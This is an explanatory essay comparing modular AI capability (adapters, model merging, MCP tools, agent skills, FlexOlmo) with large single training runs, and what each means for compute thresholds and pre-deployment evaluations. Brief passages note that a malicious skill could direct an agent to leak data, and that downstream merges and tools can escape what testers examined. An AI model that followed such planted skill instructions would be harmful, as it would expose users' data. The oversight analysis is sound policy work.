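# Will AI capability come from assembled modules or from large single models, and what does that mean for oversight?

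## How models are adapted, merged and extended, and what oversight measures

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In the first and most expensive stage of training, called pre-training, the developer starts with random parameters, feeds in text split into short pieces called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token.

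A model rarely stays as its developer released it. People who did not train it add small sets of parameters, combine it with other models, or connect it to search engines, databases and other software. Some expect a growing share of AI capability to come from assembling parts made by many people in this way. Others expect a few organisations with enormous computing budgets to keep supplying most of the capability, with later additions only directing it to particular uses. Which view is right matters for regulation, because the main tools for overseeing powerful AI are best suited to monolithic releases, in which one developer trains, tests and ships a finished model.

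### Base models and fine-tuning

A base model is any model that people adapt, merge or extend. People usually adapt one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as medical questions with good answers or one company's code. In full fine-tuning every parameter can change, so the result is a complete second model as large as the first. Storing many such models soon becomes expensive. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters fill about 350 gigabytes. A hundred specialised versions would fill about 35 terabytes.

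Changing a model's parameters requires access to them, so most public modification happens on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People publish the results on model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the largest. Its documentation page *Model Cards* sorts derivatives, which are published models made from other models, into four kinds: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions. Uploaders name the parent model themselves, in a field of the model's description. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that the site held over 1.5 million models, fewer than 30% of which named a parent. For most of the rest, nobody can simply look up the lineage, the record of which models a derivative came from.

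### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra trained parameters that changes a base model's behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model's parameters sit in rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W. Fine-tuning turns W into a new matrix W′, and the difference between the two has as many entries as W itself. LoRA leaves W alone and builds the difference out of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

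W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add up entry by entry. Whoever trains the adapter chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. In practice, a constant also scales BA up or down. During training, W stays frozen and only A and B change. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base at the first step.

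At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. Each entry of BA is one number from the column times one number from the row, so a few numbers can fill a large grid. A rank-16 adapter is the sum of sixteen such grids, and it can express only those changes to W that are regular enough to be written as such a sum. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that specialising a model needs only changes of this kind.

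A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters each, so the adapter has 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. In general, an adapter has r × (d + k) parameters, so doubling the rank doubles its size. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of the matrices and shrank the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including 350 for the shared base. An operator can add BA into W once and run the result like any other model, or keep the adapters separate and swap them between requests.

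*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, at ranks from 1 to 512. The two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized training sets, provided that the adapter covered all the layers of the network. LoRA learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces attempts and training rewards the good ones, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The researchers' explanation is that this kind of training gives the adapter little information to absorb. One of their runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the adapter has to absorb about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model already has three million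 parameters.

Adapters are adequate for most of the specialising that people do after pre-training, but they are a poor substitute for pre-training itself, which uses trillions of tokens of data. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave the weight matrices with very different internal structure, so the two methods are not interchangeable even when they score equally.

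### Merging

Merging combines the parameters of several existing models into one, usually with no further training. It differs from running the models side by side and pooling their answers. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a merged model takes no more computing resources to run than any one of the original models.

The arithmetic behind many merges comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take a fine-tuned model and subtract the base from it, parameter by parameter. The resulting list of differences is a task vector, and it records everything that fine-tuning changed. To merge two models that share a base, add both task vectors to the base, each multiplied by a weight λ:

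merged = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base)

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the same sum for any number of models. The weights in the sum are chosen by trial and error. Ilharco and colleagues tried different values and kept those that did best on held-out validation data.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model has only four parameters. One person has tuned it on computer code and another on medical text.

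| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Code model | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Medical model | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Code model minus base | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Medical model minus base | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Merge, both weights 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Merge, both weights 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

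With both weights at 0.5, the merge is the average of the two models, which halves each model's changes. With both weights at 1, the changes to the first two parameters carry over in full, because only one model had altered each of them. Coding training lowered parameter 3 and medical training raised it, so the merged value is 0.7, which neither model had. Merging researchers call this kind of conflict interference.

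Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks point in nearly unrelated directions, and they suspected that this limits interference when the vectors are added. Merges of two such models kept an average of 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. Later methods, such as TIES-Merging and DARE, set many of the task vectors' values to zero before adding them, to reduce interference further. Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to make a model less toxic. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, computed its task vector and subtracted it from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

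All of this normally requires models with the same architecture and the same base. The architecture needs to match because the sum pairs each parameter with the one in the same position, and models of different shapes have no matching positions. The base needs to match because two networks can compute exactly the same thing with their parameters in a different order.

Merging two models by averaging their weights can fail when the models order their internal units differently. For example, a tiny network can reproduce any number it is given with two units that each pass on positive values and block negative ones. The first unit multiplies its input and its output by 1, and the second multiplies both by −1, so 3 passes through the first and −3 through the second. Listing the units in the opposite order doesn't change what the network does, but averaging the two versions gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0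 for every weight, so the merged network always outputs zero. Separately trained models differ in this way across thousands of units in every layer. Fine-tuned models that share a base keep its ordering, so their units still correspond.

Models fine-tuned from the same base also stay close together, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only a little, while independently pre-trained models end up far apart. Song and Zheng give a bound showing how this distance affects an equal average of two trained models. The merged model's error exceeds the average error of the two by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of parameters, the double bars measure the distance between them, and L measures how sharply the error can curve as the parameters move. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the maximum excess error. Researchers have had some success merging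 unrelated networks by reordering their units before averaging, but merging still ordinarily requires a shared base, so people who merge models mostly depend on somebody having paid to train one.

### Tools, skills and the software around a model

Other additions leave the model's parameters unchanged. A tool is a function, such as searching the web, querying a database or running code, that outside software carries out when the model's output contains a request for it. A plug-in is a tool, or a set of tools, packaged for a particular product. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, to act on that text. The scaffold gives the model tools, some memory and a loop in which to work. It lists the available tools in the model's input, runs any tool requested in the model's output, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This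 cycle repeats until the task is done. A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is usually called an agent.

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these connectors with one common format. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. The MCP specification distinguishes hosts, the applications in which a model runs; servers, the services that offer tools and data; and clients, the connectors inside the host that connect to the servers. In an example from the project's notice of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client calls a tool by sending the method name `tools/call`, the tool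 name `search` and the query "otters". The server runs the search and returns the results. The system can then answer questions about events after the model's training ended, without any change to the model's parameters.

The Model Context Protocol spread fast. When Anthropic handed it to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, the project counted 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion. Automated rebuilds of the same software inflate these counts, so they are better evidence of how standard the protocol has become than of how many people use it. The specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and requires a host to get the user's consent before invoking one, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this requirement.

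Skills are simpler still. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the format Anthropic devised, and opened to other companies in December 2025, a skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The Agent Skills documentation describes three stages of loading. The agent first reads only the name and description of each skill. If a description fits the task, the agent reads the full instructions. It opens other files or runs bundled code only when the task requires them. An agent can therefore have many skills available while reading very little of their content at any one time.

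Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for filling in PDF forms. Claude could already understand these documents but had limited ability to fill them in. The skill supplies guidance on forms, kept in a separate file, and a ready-made script that extracts every field from a document. Claude can run the script without loading either the script or the document into its context window. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct Claude to leak data, and it advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source.

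Adapters, merged-in models, tools and skills are modules, meaning parts that someone can add to a model separately. An assembled system depends on modules from more than one source for its capability. For example, a company's support agent might run on an open-weight model from China, with an adapter that the company trained on its own records, a skill that a contractor wrote and a dozen MCP servers belonging to other firms.

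### What does not count as assembly

Quantization, which stores each parameter at lower precision, accounts for many of the derivatives on model hubs but adds no ability. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so a four-bit version rounds every parameter much more coarsely. This shrinks an eight-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and usually makes it a little less accurate. Hugging Face recommends that developers upload quantized versions for people with limited computing power. Quantization matters for oversight because it can let more people run a model, but a count of derivatives that includes quantized copies overstates how much new capability people are building.

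A "mixture of experts" is a single model, though the term also misleads by suggesting a team of specialist models. As Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, each layer holds a large pool of "experts", which are blocks of parameters, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to run for each token, so that the model can hold a great many parameters while using a small part of them at each step. The Hugging Face card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The router selects 16 of 896 experts.

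Developers normally train the experts and the router together from the start, in one run. An expert need not correspond to a recognisable subject, and developers can't expect an expert taken from one model to work in another. Song and Zheng do include mixture-of-experts designs among the ways of combining separately fine-tuned models, but the large commercial mixture-of-experts models were not built that way. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how Moonshot pre-trained its earlier trillion-parameter model as a single model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

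Kimi K2 and K3 also show why "open-weight" does not mean "modular". Anyone may download them, attach adapters to them or build them into something else, but they were produced by large, centralised training runs, as the strongest closed models were. The existence of many derivatives is compatible with capability coming from either assembled modules or large single models, because nearly all of each derivative's ability might come from its base model.

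### Two tools of oversight

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, as Thinking Machines set out for a single weight matrix. Producing the output takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards from the error takes two more such pairs, one to pass the error signal to the previous layer and one to work out how the parameter should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, since the idle experts do no arithmetic for that token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so pre-training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion,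 or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all one trillion parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the threshold for its most demanding duties at 10²⁵, between the two figures.

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Using a threshold relies on the assumption that training compute tracks capability. This is well supported for pre-training, since base models have kept improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, but it fits modules poorly. LoRA skips most of the last of the three training steps, so it needs roughly four operations per active parameter for each token instead of six, about two thirds of the usual computation. Training an adapter for Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens would take about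 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the compute used in the original run. Merging takes a few operations per parameter in total. Connecting an existing tool or writing a skill takes no training compute.

In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or an outside tester gives the model tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, and tries to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what precautions. Testing the model directly avoids having to guess its capability from compute, but it relies on the system in use being the same as the system tested. A developer who serves a model only from its own computers can keep the two fairly close, although customers still connect their own tools. With an open-weight model, the tester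 examines one set of parameters in one scaffold. A downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies or builds on a model that someone else trained, can then download those parameters, merge them with another model from the same family and give the result tools that the tester never tried.

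## The view that a few large training runs will keep supplying most capability

On one view, what downstream developers add will matter less with each new generation of base models. Several of the view's best-known proponents work at the laboratories that train the largest models, and so have a commercial interest in it. But the argument is older than those laboratories' products and starts from a pattern in the history of AI research.

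### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers planning a single project tend to treat computing power as fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what people already know about the task. This helps at first, but the built-in knowledge complicates the system and makes it harder to use the much larger amounts of computation that later become available.

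The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through a massive number of possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added.

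In assembled systems, the lesson counts most clearly against skills and elaborate scaffolds, in which people write down how to do a task, and less clearly against adapters and merges, whose parameters come from training. It does not show that the computation has to go into one company's training run. A system that sends a problem to a model a thousand times and keeps the best answer also uses computation for search.

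Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, connected the lesson to today's models in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he still held the hypothesis from his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described as basically the same as Sutton's. It holds that clever techniques matter very little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. Amodei said that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as pre-training. Scores on many kinds of task rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same number of points.

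Patel objected that companies seem to be teaching skills one at a time, in practice environments where models learn to use products such as Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is generalisation, as it was in pre-training. GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. After training on a broad sample of the web, GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them, although it had never seen that exact problem. If reinforcement learning generalises in the same way, a model that has practised with enough tools will handle an unfamiliar one without a skill written for it. This was partly a forecast, since reinforcement learning had begun with mathematics contests and code and was still spreading to many other tasks when he spoke.

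The laboratories have adopted Sutton's argument about method, but he is sceptical of language models and not persuaded that the laboratories are scaling the right thing. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom environments to learn Excel.

### What the next model absorbs

The absorption argument is that each new base model can do alone what the previous one needed added modules to do. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) reprints an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Before reasoning models existed, engineers built scaffolds, systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained models that reason before they answer. These models could take the same question without a scaffold, and using the old one in many ways made the results worse.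 Brown expects the scaffolds that people now build around reasoning models to become unnecessary too. He also expects model routers to disappear. These are separate programs that choose which model should handle a request, unlike the router inside a mixture of experts.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes its scaffold as the thinnest possible wrapper and says the secret sauce is "all in the model". His team rewrote the scaffold every three or four weeks, and it became simpler. According to Latent.Space, the team built Claude Code for the abilities it expected the next model to have. A company that builds a scaffold around the weaknesses of today's model may have to throw it away within months.

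A model can't absorb everything that modules do. It may learn to write the script that extracts fields from a PDF form, but no training run can supply a company's current customer records or permission to make a payment. Claude Code, for example, gives its model a command line and access to files. People who hold this view can therefore accept that future systems will have many connections to data and software, as long as the know-how to use them comes from the model.

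Brown's example is also a single case. Latent.Space mentions comparisons by the evaluators METR and Scale AI in which specialised harnesses had no consistent advantage over basic ones, but also notes that model companies and harness companies each have a product to sell.

### Training the parts together

People who hold this view also expect a model trained with its tools to outperform a system whose parts were developed separately. Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold adjusts the model's parameters for the whole sequence of steps it takes with the actual tools, including deciding when to search and how to respond to an error. Someone who adds a tool later, without further training, can only describe it in the model's input.

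A developer that runs both the model and the product also has the advantage of seeing where users succeed and fail. Nathan Lambert, who studies open-weight models, suggested in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects AI, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback.

However, downstream developers can also train a model with its tools if they have the weights. A commenter on Sebastian Raschka's newsletter guessed that the open-weight model GLM-5, with a little extra training for Claude Code, would probably match Anthropic's best Opus model in that scaffold. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, which makes this guess more plausible. The case for joint training is good, but joint training gives the original developer a lasting advantage only if that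 developer has data or computation that others lack.

### Why the runs should stay few

Training is a fixed cost. If a run costs $1 billion, it comes to $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $1,000 per customer for a company with one million. The larger company can charge less, or spend more on the next run.

Fortune (2026) reported that the largest data-centre companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending by early 2026. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He was still spending more cautiously than the largest data-centre companies because a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. Few organisations can make investments this large. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects AI, counts four substantial providers of closed models.

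Open-weight models have more developers, but their users are concentrated too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a small lead in performance can bring a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model. It also finds that most new derivatives build on one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Many derivatives can therefore depend on very few training runs.

### How far open-weight models trail

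The best models at any time, known as the frontier, are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

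Other groups have made similar comparisons on different tests. Hugging Face published one in Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, and 凤凰网 reports its figures in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The research group Epoch AI collects its comparisons in *Open-weight models* and covers hacking ability in Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

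| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Hugging Face, Fall 2026, via 凤凰网 | Combined leaderboard | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
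| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models. How far these models trail also depends on the subject. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test that ran every model in the same agent framework, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of tasks and the leading model solved 74%, according to 凤凰网. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

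Trends are no easier to interpret. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one general index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He also warned that the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured his figure of 93 days on 3 December, though on a different index from the same testing company.

All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not assembled systems with monolithic releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is itself a monolithic release, so if it matched Claude, that would show that another large training run had caught up. Closed models can also be part of assembled systems, as when a company connects Claude to a dozen other firms' tools. The testers also mostly ran models as their developers shipped them. AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models it tested, and says it therefore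 probably slightly underestimated their capabilities.

Modules would still have to make up a lot of ground, because anyone who builds with adapters or merges has to start from an open-weight model, some months behind the frontier. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, 31 more than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. To overtake Claude, someone would have to add more than 31 points to Kimi with modules that didn't also improve Claude. A search tool that raised both scores by 20 points would not change the gap.

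### Is a slightly older model good enough?

The main objection is that most users don't need the most capable models. If a model that trails by three months costs much less, and people can cheaply adapt it to their own work, then the largest runs may supply only a small part of the capability that people use. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 scored within a percentage point of Claude Fable 5 and cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. It also reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many models, and its ranking excludes traffic that goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

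Lambert argues in Interconnects AI that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". He still pays for the best closed model. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn 4% of the money, which would mean closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. This fits Lambert's account but is weak evidence about capability, because competition among hosts keeps the price of open models low, and a company that runs one on its own machines pays no model developer.

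A better reply is that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also came from large training runs. If customers move to them, closed laboratories lose business, but most of the capability still comes from a few developers. The objection is stronger as a point about control, because downstream developers can change these models after release. Lambert himself, in his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), describes open models as a complement to strong closed ones, suited to custom workflows inside companies.

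### What would prove the view wrong

Brown gave no date for the end of scaffolds, but the view has consequences that events could contradict by the end of 2028.

- A system that a downstream developer built from open-weight parts should not take first place on a broad index and keep it for six months. A merge or a set of adapters that did so would refute the view directly.
- Know-how added to one model should be worth less on its successors. If a scaffold or skill adds ten points to today's model and still adds ten to the model two generations later, absorption has failed. The test has to be hard enough for the later model to leave room for improvement, and it should not depend on private data, which no base model could absorb.
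- The number of organisations that pre-train models within six months of the frontier should stay below about twenty, however many derivatives appear.
- Amodei told Patel that models would do software engineering from end to end within one or two years, so by February 2028. If they manage it only inside elaborate scaffolds that other companies build and keep having to extend, more of the capability will have come from assembly than he expects.

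A laboratory could close the gap between open and closed models with another large training run, so the gap's disappearance alone would not count against the view.

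## The view that capability will increasingly be assembled from shared parts

People who expect AI capability to come from assembling shared parts often compare AI with open-source software. Thousands of programmers, most of whom never meet, maintain the Linux operating system and the Python language, and companies build products from packages that strangers wrote.

One claim is that many contributors will train small modules of parameters, which other people will combine into models that no contributor could have trained alone. The other is that working systems will get general ability from many specialised agents and tools passing work to each other, whoever trained the models inside them.

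Either claim could be true without the other. Ten agents that all run on Claude, each with different tools, would be evidence for the claim about systems but not for the claim about parameters, because one company trained every parameter. A single downloadable model with parts from ten hospitals would be evidence only for the claim about parameters. The claim about systems could still be true if a few large training runs supplied most of the know-how, but that would count against the claim about parameters.

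### Models built like open-source software

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, objects in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023) that pre-trained models never get updates. A small, well-funded team releases one, people use it as it is, and eventually somebody trains a replacement. He points out that if Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack Boolean variables, Unicode and thousands of bug fixes.

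Raffel wanted a community to be able to improve a model the way programmers improve shared code, and he described the tools this would require. Programmers share patches, small files that list only what has changed. Ordinary training changes every parameter at every step, so contributors to a model would need methods such as adapters to keep their updates small. Programmers also have tools for reconciling conflicting changes. Averaging two people's updates to a model can make them interfere with each other, but updates to separate modules would not conflict.

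The maintainers of a software project run automatic tests before accepting a patch. Models are harder to test, because people judge them by whether they are acceptable for a purpose rather than whether they are correct, and testing every proposed change on dozens of tasks could be very expensive. Users could then tell from a version number what to expect. A minor "patch release" would come with a guarantee of no significant loss on supported tasks, while a major release could replace the whole model. Someone could take a core language model, add one module for a new language and another for looking things up in Wikipedia, and specify which version of the core each module needs. Raffel and Nikhil Kandpal later presented a version-control tool for parameters in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*.

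The comparison with software is weakest at the beginning of a project. A programmer can start writing an operating system on a home computer, but modules and merges both need a base model that somebody has paid to pre-train.

Model hubs already hold many adapters and fine-tuned models, so one way to start is to reuse them. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a few dozen methods that use a router to choose among contributed models for each request, or even for each token. For example, in a method called Arrow, researchers trained a library of LoRA adapters on 256 tasks, and the router picked four adapters at every step. The system improved on ten tasks outside the 256. Improving on new tasks is the most attractive possibility for the open-source view, since it would mean that narrow modules can combine to do things that none of their makers planned.

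The survey also found that researchers rarely compared their methods with each other, even when the methods were nearly identical. Some methods need the data each adapter was trained on, which people seldom publish. Yadav and colleagues note that anyone with all the data could train a single model on it, and argue that researchers should compare their systems with such a model. A router that needs everyone's data saves some computation, but it doesn't let contributors collaborate while keeping their data private.

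### FlexOlmo

In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built a model to solve this problem. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens of public text. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A data owner, such as a hospital or a newspaper, downloads the public model and copies its feed-forward parts. The owner trains the copy on private data for 50 billion tokens and keeps everything else frozen, including the original feed-forward parts, which continue to run alongside the copy. The owner can then share the trained copy, a module or "expert" with about 4.3 billion parameters, without sharing the data.

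Every owner trains a module to work alongside the same frozen public model, which makes the modules compatible even when their owners have never been in contact. A version trained without this step averaged 38.8 points on a set of tests, hardly more than the public model's 36.9.

The combined model also needs a router, and normally a developer trains the router on everyone's data at once. FlexOlmo builds it from separate pieces. Each owner supplies a list of numbers, r, that summarises the owner's kind of text. When the model processes a token with internal representation x, it gives each module a score:

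score = r · x + b

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so the score is high when the token resembles the owner's text. The constant b is negative, which lowers the scores of modules that have competed only with the public model and not with each other. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. To add or remove a contributor, an operator adds or deletes one module and its r.

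Shi and colleagues compared a version with three added modules (mathematics, code and educational text) with several alternatives:

| Model | Average over 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate specialist models, predictions averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on pooled data, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| One model trained on pooled data, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

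Keeping the data separate therefore did not lower the score at equal compute, but the score was 3.7 points below what a developer could get by pooling all the data and using twice the computation. On a broader set of tests, the full version, with seven added modules, scored 52.4, while the public model scored 42.4. None of the seven specialists beat the public model's average by itself. Some of the gain may come from size, since the combined model uses 20 billion parameters for each token and the public model uses seven billion.

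Sharing a module leaks a little of its training data. When prompted with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that wasn't trained on them.

These results are the best evidence that separately trained parameters can be combined into a better model. But Ai2 trained all seven modules itself, on data chosen to imitate private collections, so the experiment did not test whether real organisations would take part. The modules are also large, and each was trained on a twentieth as many tokens as the public model, far more than a typical adapter.

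A follow-up paper, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. The researchers found that freezing all the shared parts no longer worked, so they let these parts change in the later stages and then averaged them. Their model, with separate modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. Simply averaging the weights of specialists that had gone through similar training gave 6.5, because the weights had moved too far apart.

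Modules take less training to update. If each subject takes one unit of training and a developer adds ten subjects one at a time, separate modules take 10 units in total, while retraining on everything each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. But the modular model scored about ten points below the retrained one on code, and its chat score fell from 48.9 before the additions to 38.7, compared with 43.2 for the retrained model.

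A model can have parts that are usable separately without having many contributors. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) pre-trained a mixture of experts in one run on a trillion tokens, requiring the model to route all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on tests in a given subject by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. If large developers adopt this method, their models will become modular, but their training will remain as centralised as before.

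### From AI services to a patchwork of agents

The claim about systems is older than today's language models. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, each of which performs a limited task. He argued that this collection would become general because advances in AI gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Once that research is automated, one of the services will be developing new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a talk that January, he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". A collection that can produce whatever service a client asks for is as useful as a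 general mind, without any one part having to do everything.

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Since then, single general models have come to translate, write code and answer medical questions, which is less like the many differentiated services Drexler described. He has since written that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He still thinks the broader picture holds, because general models now direct more specialised ones. He gives the example of Stanford's Biomni, in which one language model coordinates 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

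*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself.

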